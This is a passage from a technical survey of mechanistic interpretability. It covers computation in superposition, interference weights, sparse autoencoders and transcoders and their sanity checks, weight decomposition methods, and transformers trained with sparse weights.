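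The guarantee is about growth rates and is not very informative about networks of realistic size. Shi and colleagues note that log⁸ d is about 25 billion for a million features. Dividing by ε² = 0.01 gives 2.5 trillion neurons, five times as many as using one neuron per pair of features. At m = 1,024, the formula for the connection probability exceeds 1 when there are more than about 50 features.

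The sparse input weights also depend on each feature arriving on its own input. If the features arrive in superposition, the layer must first estimate each one from its direction, and the required width rises to about √d/ε², up to logarithmic factors. The actual input matrix is then the product of the sparse matrix and the matrix of feature directions. If those directions are dense, so is the product, and only someone who knows the features can see the sparsity.

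Sparse weights are not essential either. Hänni and colleagues prove that a layer with dense random weights and no bias makes every pairwise AND readable, at a width of order 1/ε² up to logarithmic factors. For a given pair, the readout adds the activations of neurons to which both features contribute with the same sign and subtracts the others. This layer was not trained to compute ANDs, so finding one with a probe in a real network does not show that the network uses it. *Compressed Computation* (2025) studies the same task with inputs that are not in superposition, and describes the circuits in its toy model as dense.

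Stacking such layers also makes small readout errors grow from one layer to the next. Hänni and colleagues insert extra layers that round the values back towards 0 and 1. For a fixed number of active features, a deep network of width m can then imitate a logic circuit with about m^1.5 gates per layer, up to logarithmic factors, on all but a negligible share of inputs. All of these results assume sparse on/off features, and Hänni and colleagues leave open how many features in real networks are like this.

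### A limit from counting

The layer above computes one fixed set of functions. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) consider a single architecture that must be able to compute any ordered list of d' ANDs, given suitable weights. Storing which of d' features are active takes only on the order of log d' dimensions when few are active at once, as explained earlier, but an architecture that can compute every such list needs a width of order √(d' log d').

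The lower bound comes from counting functions. If the weights of an architecture take up B bits, they have at most 2^B settings, so the architecture can compute at most 2^B different functions. Listing the same d' ANDs in a different order counts as a different function, and there are d'! orders, so B must be at least log₂(d'!), which is roughly d' log₂ d'. A fixed number of m × m layers with a fixed number of bits per weight holds on the order of m² bits, so m² must be at least on the order of d' log d'.

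Ignoring all constants, an architecture with m = 1,024 neurons per layer can compute any list of up to about 65,536 ANDs, because m² = 1,048,576 = 65,536 × 16 and 16 is log₂ 65,536. Storing their results takes on the order of 16 dimensions, while 1,024 dimensions could store on the order of 2^1,024 features. The unknown constants could change any of these figures considerably, but not the gap between the two growth rates.

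Adler and Shavit also extend the bound to networks that make mistakes on a fixed share, below one half, of the relevant inputs. The bound does not apply to a network built for one particular function, so it does not contradict the all-pairs construction. Computing all pairs in a fixed order is a single function, so the weights do not have to specify which of many functions to compute.

Adler and Shavit also give a construction that comes close to the limit, with on the order of √d' × log d' neurons, or 4,096 for 65,536 ANDs. Hänni and colleagues assign a random set of neurons to each input, while Adler and Shavit mostly assign a set to each output, and both inputs to an AND feed into that output's set. This works well when each input takes part in at most about d'^(1/4) ANDs, which is 16 in this example. Inputs that take part in more ANDs need a different arrangement because the sets they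 feed into would overlap too much. The basic construction allows two active inputs, and the number of neurons required grows exponentially with the number of active inputs. According to Adler and Shavit, later work with Dan Alistarh found the same routing in small networks trained by gradient descent.

On this account, the number of features a network can compute depends mainly on the number of weights and only indirectly on the number of neurons. The bound also limits pruning, because removing weights eventually leaves too few bits to specify every function in the family. A network for one particular function may still compress well.

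### Connections that exist only because features share space

When features overlap, the connections between them also overlap. In the triangle from the toy model, the matrix W^T W has ones on its diagonal and −1/2 everywhere else. Reproducing the input requires only the ones. The −1/2 connections between features exist because three features share two dimensions. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call such connections interference weights.

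There are two proposed ways to identify interference weights. One compares the observed connections with those the network would ideally have if its features did not share space. The other removes a connection and measures the change in loss, since removing an interference weight should do no harm. These ideas were tested on an autoencoder with 100 features in 20 dimensions. When it was trained twice from different random starts, the useful connections were strongly positive both times, while the interference weights in one run were unrelated to those in the other.

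In that model, the useful connections were also larger than the interfering ones, so they were easy to pick out. When Olah and colleagues replaced the identity with a more complicated target, using 128 features in 16 dimensions, the two kinds of connection overlapped in size, so discarding the smallest would have removed some useful ones. The researchers describe these results as preliminary and have low confidence in them.

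*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a follow-up from Transformer Circuits Thread, found clearer evidence in a trained one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and a 256-dimensional residual stream. The paper replaces the MLP neurons with 4,096 more interpretable units and writes out the roughly 331 million direct connections among tokens, positions, units and outputs. The strongest direct connection from the token "IN" to an output favours "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training data, so the connection can only make predictions worse.

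Both large and small connections included helpful and harmful ones. Ranking connections by their effect on the model's output worked better than ranking them by size. Removing the 70% with the least effect raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, the unit of prediction error, and removing 85% raised it by 0.1. Most connections were therefore nearly unnecessary. But the remaining 15% amount to about 50 million, about 17 times the number of parameters in the original model, so a network's computation may be too large to read even if it is sparse in terms of its features.

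### Do small trained networks compute in superposition?

The constructions show what a network could do with suitable weights, but not whether training finds such weights. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) introduced a small test case called compressed computation in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. A network with 50 neurons receives 100 sparse features, each between −1 and 1 when present, and must output the ReLU of each one. A simple strategy is to handle 50 features perfectly and ignore the rest. Their trained network did better than this, which suggested that it was computing 100 functions with 50 neurons. However, they suspected from the start that the solution depended less on sparsity than it should.

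Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to a side effect of the architecture. Braun and colleagues had embedded the features along random directions in a 1,000-dimensional residual stream. Such directions overlap slightly, typically by about 0.03, so the stream carried a little of each feature into the outputs for the others. The neurons could lower the loss by cancelling some of this leakage. Bhagat and colleagues showed that the task is equivalent to training a plain one-layer network on the target

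y = ReLU(x) + Mx,

where M is a matrix that mixes the features. Without M, the network did no better than the simple strategy on sparse inputs. A network trained with M also fell back to that level as soon as they fine-tuned it on the clean target. The advantage grew with the size of the entries of M up to about 0.03, and the neurons mostly read and wrote along the 50 directions in which M was strongest. A solution that they built by hand from M alone showed the same pattern but did not match the trained network's loss, so part of the mechanism remains unexplained.

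In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the residual connection, which also removed M, and trained the network on the fourth power of the error. Doubling an error multiplies its square by 4 but its fourth power by 16, so this loss favours many small errors over a few large ones. The network still handled half the features and ignored the other half when trained on the squared error, but with the fourth power it handled all 100 about equally well. Its loss was then about 28 times lower than the simple strategy's. Powers of 2.5, 3, 6 and 8 also spread the error evenly.

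The trained weights resemble the sparse codes in the construction of Hänni and colleagues. Each feature has large input weights, averaging 0.34, on five to seven of the 50 neurons, and weights near −0.02 on the others. Each neuron serves 10 to 12 features. About 11% of the input weights are therefore large, although the loss did not reward sparsity, and the rest are small but not exactly zero. To test the code, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim placed the activations produced by one feature on another feature's neurons. In every case, the second feature's output was the strongest. The network also reduces interference by shrinking all its outputs to about 81% of their correct size.

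Which neurons serve each feature hardly affects the loss. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim replaced the trained weights with a description that uses only three numbers and a list of which neurons serve which features, the loss rose by 13%. Random assignments of five neurons per feature, adjusted to balance the load and reduce overlaps, did about as well, with a loss 12% above the trained network's.

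Heimersheim is an author of all three papers, so the dispute is partly researchers revising their own earlier interpretation. They now think that the original network probably did not compute in superposition and that the version with the fourth-power loss probably does. The evidence for the second claim is strong for this network because it includes interventions and a nearly complete account of the weights. But it comes from a single layer and one artificial task, and because the result depends on the loss function, similar codes may not appear in every network with sparse features.

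### Splitting neurons without adding weights

Even if the number of weights limits what a layer can compute, the number of neurons may matter separately. *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (Kong, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) tested this by spreading the same number of nonzero weights over more neurons. Kong and colleagues expected features to interfere less when fewer of them share each neuron.

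The method first trains a dense network for 25 epochs (passes through the training data). It then replaces each neuron with α sub-neurons and divides the original neuron's input weights among them, so that each input connects to exactly one sub-neuron. With α = 2, a neuron with 32 inputs becomes two neurons with 16 inputs each. Each sub-neuron receives a copy of the original bias and output weights. Copying the output weights adds parameters, so the method removes the smallest weights in both layers until the parameter count matches the original. The positions of the zeros then stay fixed while training continues for another 25 epochs. The unsplit network trains for the same total time.

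Splitting a neuron changes what the network computes, because the ReLU of a sum differs from the sum of the ReLUs. Ignoring biases, if one half of a neuron's inputs contributes 2 and the other −1, the original neuron outputs 1, but the two sub-neurons output 2 and 0. The second round of training has to correct these differences and can also make use of the new neurons.

Kong and colleagues first used logical formulas whose features they knew. One formula had eight clauses of four inputs each and was true if all four inputs of at least one clause were on. A network with eight neurons reached 78.7% accuracy. Splitting each neuron in two while keeping the inputs of each clause together raised this to 99.4%, and splitting the inputs at random raised it to 88.7%. For this example they trained for 1,000 epochs before the split and 1,000 after it, much longer than usual. In shorter runs over a range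 of sizes, the gains were generally larger with few neurons or many clauses, though with eight neurons they levelled off at about 16 clauses.

Kong and colleagues then tested image classification, mostly using fixed image embeddings from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on images and text. In the other tests, they trained a convolutional network together with the classifier. The true features of images are unknown, so they grouped inputs with similar patterns of weights and kept each group together. The table gives the percentage of test images classified correctly.

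| Task | Neurons before the split | Unsplit | Grouped split | Random split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, CLIP embeddings | 4 | 32.7 | 50.8 | 51.3 |
| | 8 | 57.8 | 65.7 | 65.9 |
| | 16 | 69.7 | 72.7 | 72.8 |
| | 128 | 79.2 | 79.4 | 79.3 |
| ImageNet-100, CLIP embeddings | 3 | 38.5 | 59.5 | 60.3 |
| | 16 | 88.6 | 89.1 | 89.2 |
| CIFAR-100, convolutional, 256-dimensional embedding | 8 | 14.1 | 48.4 | 47.9 |
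| | 16 | 48.0 | 50.8 | 50.9 |
| | 128 | 59.7 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| CIFAR-100, convolutional, 512-dimensional embedding | 4 | 1.0 | 21.7 | 3.7 |
| | 8 | 1.0 | 42.3 | 14.9 |
| | 16 | 13.8 | 50.4 | 50.0 |

The gains are large in very narrow layers and almost vanish by 128 neurons. On the full ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, random splits of a five-layer network added about one percentage point at six neurons per layer and 0.1 points at 16. The gains were larger on harder tasks. With ten neurons and CLIP embeddings, random splitting added 0.8 points when the classifier had to distinguish 40 classes and 5.9 points when there were 100.

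The largest gains in the convolutional tests need a separate explanation, because some unsplit networks scored 1.0%, no better than guessing among 100 classes. Splitting may have helped these networks mainly by making training work at all.

### What random splits say about the mechanism

With CLIP embeddings, random splits did as well as grouped ones. Kong and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes mainly from fewer collisions between features, and less from which features are grouped together. They count a collision when one neuron connects to all the inputs of two different clauses. For four-input clauses and α = 2, they calculate that random splitting should reduce the expected number of collisions by a factor of about 2^7 = 128.

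The same calculation shows that a random split can leave some clauses without a sub-neuron that receives all their inputs. Before the split, all eight neurons in the Boolean example connect to every input. Afterwards, a given clause has on average only about one sub-neuron that receives all four of its inputs. By the paper's formula, it would take about 41 original neurons to have a 95% chance that every clause has at least one such sub-neuron, and the example has eight. If each neuron's 32 inputs are divided evenly at random, about three of the eight clauses will have none. This probably explains why the random split gained only about half as much as the split that kept clauses together.

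Kong and colleagues support their account with two measures of interference, but both improve partly as a direct result of the split. One is the total capacity of the features, which cannot exceed the number of neurons. For 32 inputs and eight original neurons, it rose from 3.9 to 7.0 with clause-based splits and to 6.8 with random ones. But splitting at least doubled the number of neurons, so the features did not use a larger share of the available capacity. The other measure is the average cosine similarity between the neurons' weight vectors, which fell from 0.29 to 0.15 with clause-based splits and to 0.17 with random ones. Two neurons that each keep a random half of their inputs have only a quarter of the inputs in common, which by itself would roughly halve the similarity. Both measures differ little between the two kinds of split, although clause-based splits gave consistently higher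 accuracy on the Boolean tasks.

A more informative control experiment, on CIFAR-100 with CLIP embeddings, used the same number of sub-neurons and nonzero weights but chose each sub-neuron's inputs independently, so some inputs connected to several sub-neurons and others to none. With four original neurons, this control scored 51.0%, compared with 50.9% for the random split without overlap and 32.7% for the unsplit network. With eight, it scored 64.8%, compared with 65.8% and 57.8%. Where splitting helped most, then, nearly all of the gain came without dividing the inputs into non-overlapping sets. Kong and colleagues emphasize that this division matters, and the control did fall below the unsplit network at 32 and 64 neurons.

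Splitting may also help because a narrow layer restricts everything after it. If a layer has four neurons, the scores for all 100 classes must be functions of four numbers. Splitting gives the output layer more inputs, which would help most with narrow layers and many classes, as the experiments found. This explanation overlaps with the idea that too many features share too few neurons, but it does not require splitting to stop particular features from interfering on particular neurons. The results show that width can matter when the number of nonzero weights is fixed, but are less clear about how much of the benefit comes from reduced interference among input features.

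These results also give little evidence about whether people can understand the split networks. Kong and colleagues found that clause-based splits produced neurons that matched the clauses more closely, but they call this analysis preliminary. In their plots of the randomly split Boolean network, the pattern for a clause is broken up across several neurons. That network's accuracy still rose by ten points, so better performance after a split is weak evidence that individual neurons have become easier to interpret.

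## Describing a dense network with sparse parts

Splitting a neuron changes the network, but other methods leave a trained network unchanged and look for a sparse description of it. Some describe its activations as sums of a few directions from a long list, and others describe its weight matrices as sums of simple parts. The zeros are in the description, so a sparse description does not by itself show that the network's own code is less distributed than it looked.

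### Sparse autoencoders

The toy autoencoder packs many sparse features into a few dimensions, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to unpack them. It maps an activation vector h to a much wider row of units, called latents, and rebuilds h from the few latents that are active:

z = ReLU(Uh + b)

ĥ = Dz + c

Each row of U determines when one latent fires, and the matching column of D is the direction that the latent adds to the reconstruction ĥ. Training minimizes the average of

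|h − ĥ|² + λ Σ_i |z_i|.

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is an L1 penalty weighted by λ, which encourages sparsity. The columns of D usually have length 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty just by shrinking the latents and lengthening the columns. If h really is a sum of a few feature directions, the columns of D should ideally end up close to those directions and z close to the feature values.

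Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, were among the first to try this on language models. They used the transpose of U as D, left out c, and worked mainly on the residual streams of two small models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. On automated description scores, which are correlations between predicted and actual activations, the latents did better on average than single channels, random directions, and the directions found by principal and independent component analysis. This advantage shrank with depth and had almost disappeared by the last layer. Scores also varied widely between latents, and the first five in one dictionary ranged from −0.11 to 0.57.

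The same study tested whether latents affect behaviour, using sentences such as "Alice gave a snack to", which the model must complete with the right name. Changing latents moved the prediction towards a different name with fewer edits than changing principal components did. This advantage disappeared when λ was zero, so it came from the sparsity penalty and not merely from a large dictionary.

Later designs mostly change how the SAE limits activity, partly because an L1 penalty makes every active latent too small. Shi and colleagues describe several. TopK SAEs keep a fixed number of latents per token, BatchTopK SAEs fix only the average number per token across a batch, and JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each latent. The dictionaries have also grown. One for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million latents, of which about 12 million ever fired. These numbers don't measure how many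 features the model has, because the experimenter chooses the size of the dictionary.

### Transcoders

An SAE rebuilds an activation, while a transcoder imitates a layer. If g(h) is the output of an MLP layer on input h, a transcoder learns

g(h) ≈ D ReLU(Uh + b) + c

with the same kind of sparsity penalty. The equation has the same form as the SAE's, but the target is the layer's output instead of its input. An SAE trained on an MLP's output can describe what the layer wrote without showing how the layer computed it. Each transcoder latent reads from the layer's input and writes to its output, so it proposes a step in the computation.

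This makes connections between layers easier to trace. The direct contribution of an earlier latent i to a later latent j is z_i × (D_i · u_j), where D_i is the direction that i writes and u_j is the direction that j reads. If the inner product is 0.5 and z_i is 3, latent i adds 1.5 to the input of latent j. Only z_i changes from one text to another. With SAEs, the path runs through the MLP's own nonlinear function, so the strength of the connection also changes with the text.

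The inner product describes the transcoder, and it describes the original model only as far as the transcoder imitates it accurately. It also takes the movement of information by attention as given. The evidence on accuracy is mixed. According to Shi and colleagues, the 2024 paper that introduced this use of transcoders found them as good as SAEs or better on three small models, while the team behind Gemma Scope, an open collection of SAEs, found them worse in six layers of Gemma 2 2B. Even with a transcoder that had 10 million latents and wrote to several layers at once, about 39% of the traced influence from input to output in an 18-layer model passed through the transcoder's error terms.

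### Sanity checks against random directions

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) first tested SAEs on synthetic data whose true features were known. The researchers drew 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 features active on average, and gave each SAE 3,200 latents and the correct level of sparsity. They counted a direction as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. When all features were equally common, three of the four designs reproduced about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. BatchTopK, for example, recovered 3 of the 3,200. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, all four designs reproduced about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others only 7–9%, nearly all belonging to the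 most common features.

This test is hard because the width that sparse optimization needs grows as k log(d/k), which is about 101 here before any constant factor, and the data have 100 dimensions. TopK's success shows that the directions could still be recovered in the simpler case. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found the features.

The second test used Gemma-2-2B, where nobody knows the true features. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with 73,728 latents and compared them with versions in which some part stayed at or near its random starting values. Some versions froze either the decoder D or the encoder U. Another let each decoder direction move but kept its cosine similarity with its starting direction at 0.8 or more. The table gives the results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents. The probing columns show how accurately the best one or five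 latents identify a concept. Causal editing tests whether swapping latents can change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others.

| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near its start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Decoder frozen | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
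| Encoder frozen | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Automated descriptions scored 0.88 for the SAE kept near its starting directions and 0.90 for the trained one. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that any given feature direction has a chance below 10^−315 of lying within the allowed range of one of the starting directions. The constrained SAE therefore almost certainly did not contain the model's features in the strict sense, yet it did about as well as the trained one on two of the tests that people use to show that an SAE has found them.

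No single control came close to the trained SAEs on every measure, so Korznikov and colleagues' claim that the controls "match" them is too strong. Across the layers and models they tested, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for single-latent probing and 20 of 30 for editing. The soft constraint also allows some learning. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can have 36% of its squared length in a new direction, and the encoder can still learn when each latent fires. Tightening the limit to 0.95, which leaves about 10%, lowered the editing score only to 0.68. But with the encoder frozen, only about 30% of the latents had description scores above 0.7.

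More specific tests distinguish trained from random dictionaries more clearly. Shi and colleagues describe work on a chess-playing transformer in which SAE latents captured 48% of a set of board properties, compared with 11% when the transformer was untrained, while linear probes reached 98%. SAEs therefore find some of the structure the network learned in training, but miss much of it. Their high scores on general benchmarks are weak evidence that a dense model's activations are sparse sums of the directions an SAE finds.

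### Splitting and absorption

Some failures follow from the SAE's objective. When a dictionary gets wider, several narrower latents often replace one broad latent, which is known as splitting. Cunningham and colleagues found separate latents for apostrophes in different contexts, such as "'ll" and "'t". These could be finer features that the model uses, but splitting can also occur when no finer features exist. Shi and colleagues report an example by Makelov and colleagues in which the data come from two clusters in 100 dimensions. Over a wide range of penalties, a dictionary of 1,000 random latents has a lower loss than the best dictionary of two latents.

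Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose one feature is "starts with S" and another is "the word *short*", so the second never appears without the first. If each feature has its own latent, the word "short" activates both, and the L1 penalty is 2 if each has a value of 1. The SAE can instead learn a "short" latent that writes both directions and an "S" latent that doesn't fire on that word. The reconstruction is identical, and the penalty falls to 1, or to about 1.41 if the "short" latent's direction must have length 1. The "S" latent then seems to detect all words starting with S, but it has an unexplained exception.

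Shi and colleagues describe this case in Gemma-2-2B. A latent for words beginning with S did not activate on "short", and a latent for the word itself carried the information about its first letter. Removing the second latent reduced the correct letter's score relative to the other letters by more than 6, while no other latent had an effect above 0.5. Matryoshka SAEs, which must also reconstruct the activation from smaller parts of the dictionary, reduced absorption on this spelling task from 0.49 to 0.05 but explained two percentage points less variance.

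Splitting and absorption make it risky to use latents to infer how distributed a model's representations are. A concept may have ten latents because it has ten parts, or only because using ten latents lowered the penalty.

### What an SAE can recover in principle

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, ask when recovery is possible. They analyze an SAE without biases or an L1 penalty, applied to features that form antipodal pairs and polygons as in the toy model. In their solution, the latents have the true feature directions, and the latent values are ReLU(W^T W f). This is the output of the toy decoder without its bias, so the SAE makes the same errors as that decoder. For an antipodal pair with feature values (1.0, 0.8), the latents are (0.2, 0).

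Recovery becomes exact only as features become so rare that almost no input contains two of them. An SAE could therefore recover little from a dense model that uses superposition heavily, if features that share dimensions often occur together.

These errors are in feature values, but the learned directions can also be wrong, even when reconstruction is exact. For example, four ReLU latents, one for each direction along two axes, can exactly reconstruct every point in a plane, regardless of which features produced it. Cui and colleagues' proof of uniqueness assumes that features are very rare and that the number of latents equals the number of features, which is unknown for trained language models.

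### An entropy-based count of features

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, use an SAE to estimate how many features a layer carries per neuron. They add up the activation of each latent over many inputs and divide by the total for all latents, which gives a share p_i. The effective number of features is

F = e^H, where H = −Σ_i p_i ln p_i,

and dividing by the number of neurons N gives F/N. If four latents have equal shares, F is 4, and a layer of two neurons carries two features per neuron. If the shares are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, F falls to about 2.6 because one latent dominates.

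In toy models, this measure correlated at 0.94 with the true amount of superposition. In networks trained on algorithmic tasks, F/N did not exceed 1, probably because the features in those tasks are not sparse. In Pythia-70M, it peaked in the early MLP layers.

The count depends on the SAE's dictionary size and sparsity penalty, and it cannot exceed the number of latents. Splitting each of four equal latents into two would double F without any change to the network. Bereska and colleagues report that the count stabilizes as the dictionary grows if the penalty is suitable, but the formula does not measure whether feature directions overlap. The count is more useful for comparing layers or networks under the same SAE settings than as an absolute number of features.

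### Sparse circuits among ordinary neurons

SAEs became popular partly because circuits made of neurons seemed too large to study. In Pythia-70M, for example, Shi and colleagues report that about 100 SAE latents explained most of the model's behaviour on subject–verb agreement, while it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that such comparisons used the wrong coordinates. Earlier work measured the MLP's output after it had returned to the residual stream, where the axes are arbitrary, while this paper used the activations inside the MLP, immediately after its nonlinear function.

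Researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B on sentence openings such as "The parents", where the model must prefer "are" to "is". They used 300 pairs of sentences to rank neurons by their estimated effect on this preference, then kept the top neurons and set the rest to their average activation. Circuits of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from MLP outputs. With a better ranking method, a circuit of about 200 neurons was almost sufficient and almost entirely necessary for the behaviour, and about as good as SAE circuits of the same size.

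On questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", the researchers found 257 important neurons and picked out 23 whose descriptions suggested roles such as "Texas" or "say a capital". Changing one neuron's activation switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 such questions. But picking neurons by their descriptions makes the circuit look tidier than it is, and altering the activations of the group meant to represent "state" did not change the top answer.

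The results suggest that MLP layers are less distributed than researchers assumed, at least for one narrow task at a time. They do not show that neurons have single meanings, because a neuron in the agreement circuit may serve hundreds of other tasks. Setting the other neurons to their averages also preserves whatever they contribute equally to every sentence. A code that uses 200 neurons to distinguish singular from plural is still distributed. The connections were less sparse, and a little over 80% faithfulness required about 100,000 edges. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

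### Decomposing weights instead of activations

Even a perfect list of features would not explain how the network computes with them. The connections between overlapping features include the interference weights that Olah and colleagues described, and nobody can yet reliably separate these from useful weights. Advocates of parameter decomposition therefore divide the weights into components, each meant to do one part of the computation. These components can also cover attention layers and span several heads.

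Attribution-based parameter decomposition, which Braun and colleagues introduced in 2025, splits all the network's parameters into components that must add up to the original weights. Each component must have low rank, and only a few should be needed on any one input. Shi and colleagues report that the method recovered the known mechanisms in toy models, including models with features in superposition, but that it required a lot of computation and was sensitive to its settings.

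Stochastic parameter decomposition, from the same group, divides each matrix into rank-one components. Each component computes a weighted sum of its inputs and multiplies a fixed vector by the result. For every input, the method learns an importance g between 0 and 1 for each component. During training it multiplies the component by a random number between g and 1, and the network's output must stay nearly the same. A component with importance 0 must therefore be removable, wholly or partly, without changing the output much. The training objective also pushes as many importances as possible towards 0.

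A four-by-four matrix shows what these methods look for and why the answer may not be unique:

```
W =  1  1  1  1
     1  1 -1 -1
     1  1  1  1
     1  1 -1 -1
```

All 16 entries are nonzero, but two rank-one components reproduce W exactly. There are at least two ways to choose them:

| Decomposition | Component reads | Component writes to the four outputs | Value read from (1, 0, 0, 0) | Value read from (1, 0, 1, 0) |
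|---|---|---|---|---|
| By inputs | x₁ + x₂ | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| By inputs | x₃ + x₄ | (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0 | 1 |
| By outputs | x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 1 | 2 |
| By outputs | x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄ | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 |

Both decompositions use 12 nonzero weights, so the number of weights gives no reason to prefer either one. The input (1, 0, 0, 0) needs only one component in the decomposition by inputs but both in the decomposition by outputs. The input (1, 0, 1, 0) needs both components in the decomposition by inputs but only one in the decomposition by outputs. If the first two inputs rarely occur together with the last two, the decomposition by inputs needs fewer components on average. The sparsity of the data therefore helps determine which parts the method finds in a fixed set of weights.

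The largest test so far applied the newest method in this family, adversarial parameter decomposition, to a language model with about 67 million parameters. This method searches for the most damaging multipliers instead of relying on random ones. It divided the model's 28 million non-embedding parameters into 38,912 rank-one components. About 6,500 to 7,000 components stayed in use, whether the researchers allowed half as many in total or four times as many. In transcoders of the same model, the number of latents in use grew with the size of the dictionary. The stable count of components is some evidence against arbitrary splitting. But a longer search found combinations of supposedly unimportant components whose removal changed the output drastically, so the decomposition did not fully meet the method's own requirement.

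### Sparse Weight Decomposition

Parameter decomposition is designed to use few components on each input, but each component may have dense weights. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, make the components themselves sparse. They approximate a matrix by the product of a sparse reading matrix and a sparse writing matrix, with a fixed total number of nonzero entries. Each unit between the two matrices is a rank-one path with few connections. Both decompositions in the table have this form and use 25% fewer nonzero weights than W. All the units run on every input, so the description has sparse weights but not sparse activations.

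Finding the best sparse factors is computationally hard, so the method alternates between improving the two matrices. It minimizes errors in the layer's output on a small sample of text. To extract a circuit, Yan and colleagues rank the units by their estimated effect on a task, then use ablation to test whether the top units are sufficient and necessary for the task.

A version of one GPT-2 Small MLP matrix with half as many nonzero weights came close to the original model's loss after a few thousand tokens of text. Transcoders and an adapted parameter decomposition needed about a million. The sparse version's circuits also needed fewer edges to reach the same performance on all four tasks. Results were similar for single matrices in larger models, up to Qwen3.5-27B. When Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small with sparse versions, the errors accumulated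 and the loss was 3.90. Retraining only the nonzero values lowered it to 3.44, close to the 3.45 of a model they had trained with sparse weights from the start.

Comparing methods by their number of edges favours a method designed to limit edges. Yan and colleagues partly address this by testing two exact but dense factorizations of the same matrix. These needed more edges for the same performance, so dividing a matrix into units is not enough to reduce the number of edges. The result is also sparse only relative to the original matrix. The GPT-2 matrix connects 3,072 neurons to 768 channels, so removing half its weights still leaves about 1.2 million. The study interprets only six individual units, four of which seemed to concern numbers or quantities.

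### Does a decomposition describe the network or its own objective?

Critics can object that any of these methods will find sparse parts because it searches for them. Yan and colleagues accept much of this, saying that their units are not unique and can depend on the objective, the sample text, the random start and the number of weights allowed. For example, with three quarters of the weights removed, factors fitted to the weights alone differed from the original matrix by 37% of its size, and factors fitted to text differed by 42%, but the factors fitted to text preserved the model's predictions better. Yan and colleagues also score each circuit against the factorized replacement, so a small circuit may be more faithful to the replacement than to the original network.

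The objection also applies to SAEs, where splitting and absorption lower the penalty without revealing anything new about the model. Decomposing weights avoids describing activations that later layers ignore, but it still requires a choice of what counts as simple. Attribution-based decomposition also assumes that separate mechanisms add up in the weights, which Olah and colleagues doubt. The main reason for decomposing weights was to separate useful connections from interference, but Shi and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether it does so on a network where the interference is known.

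## Transformers trained with almost all weights at zero

When a method finds sparse parts in a dense network, it is hard to tell how much of the sparsity belongs to the network rather than to the method. Another approach is to train the network with sparse weights. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers in which nearly every weight is exactly zero, then looked for circuits among the models' own neurons and channels. They released the work in November 2025, and it appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026.

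### Why few connections discourage spreading a concept

A neuron can read a concept only through nonzero weights on the channels that carry it. Five neurons need five weights to read a concept from one channel, but 50 if the concept is spread across ten channels and each neuron reads all of them. The neurons that write the concept also need ten times as many weights. A dense network already has all of these weights, so spreading a concept requires no extra ones. When the number of nonzero weights is fixed, each weight used to spread a concept is unavailable for another computation. Polysemantic neurons also take up more weights, because a neuron that responds to several unrelated features usually needs connections for each of them. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a summary for general readers, describes the goal as a network with many more neurons,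 each with a few dozen connections instead of thousands.

The budget also means that the residual stream can't be rotated freely, because a rotation would fill in the zeros of every matrix that reads from the stream or writes to it. The individual channels therefore become a privileged basis. To keep zeros in the stream at zero, Gao and colleagues normalize it with RMSNorm, which only rescales the vector. The more common LayerNorm also subtracts the average, which would turn zeros into other values.

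Sparse connections alone do not make room for more features, so Gao and colleagues also widen their models while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant. Kong and colleagues did something similar when they split neurons in small classifiers.

### The training loop

Most of the models have eight layers and 2,048 residual channels. They resemble GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and their training data is Python code that two later OpenAI models had written. Each training step has the same parts:

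1. Compute the loss and its gradient for every weight, including those at zero.
2. Update every weight with AdamW, a standard optimizer that uses running averages of past gradients.
3. In each matrix, keep the largest weights by absolute value and set the rest to zero.
4. During the first half of training, lower the number of weights to keep.

A weight that was set to zero can become nonzero again. If the smallest nonzero weight in a matrix is 0.02 and an update moves a zero weight to 0.03, training keeps the 0.03 weight and sets the 0.02 weight to zero. The positions of the nonzero weights can therefore keep changing during training, unlike in the networks of Kong and colleagues, where they stay fixed after the split.

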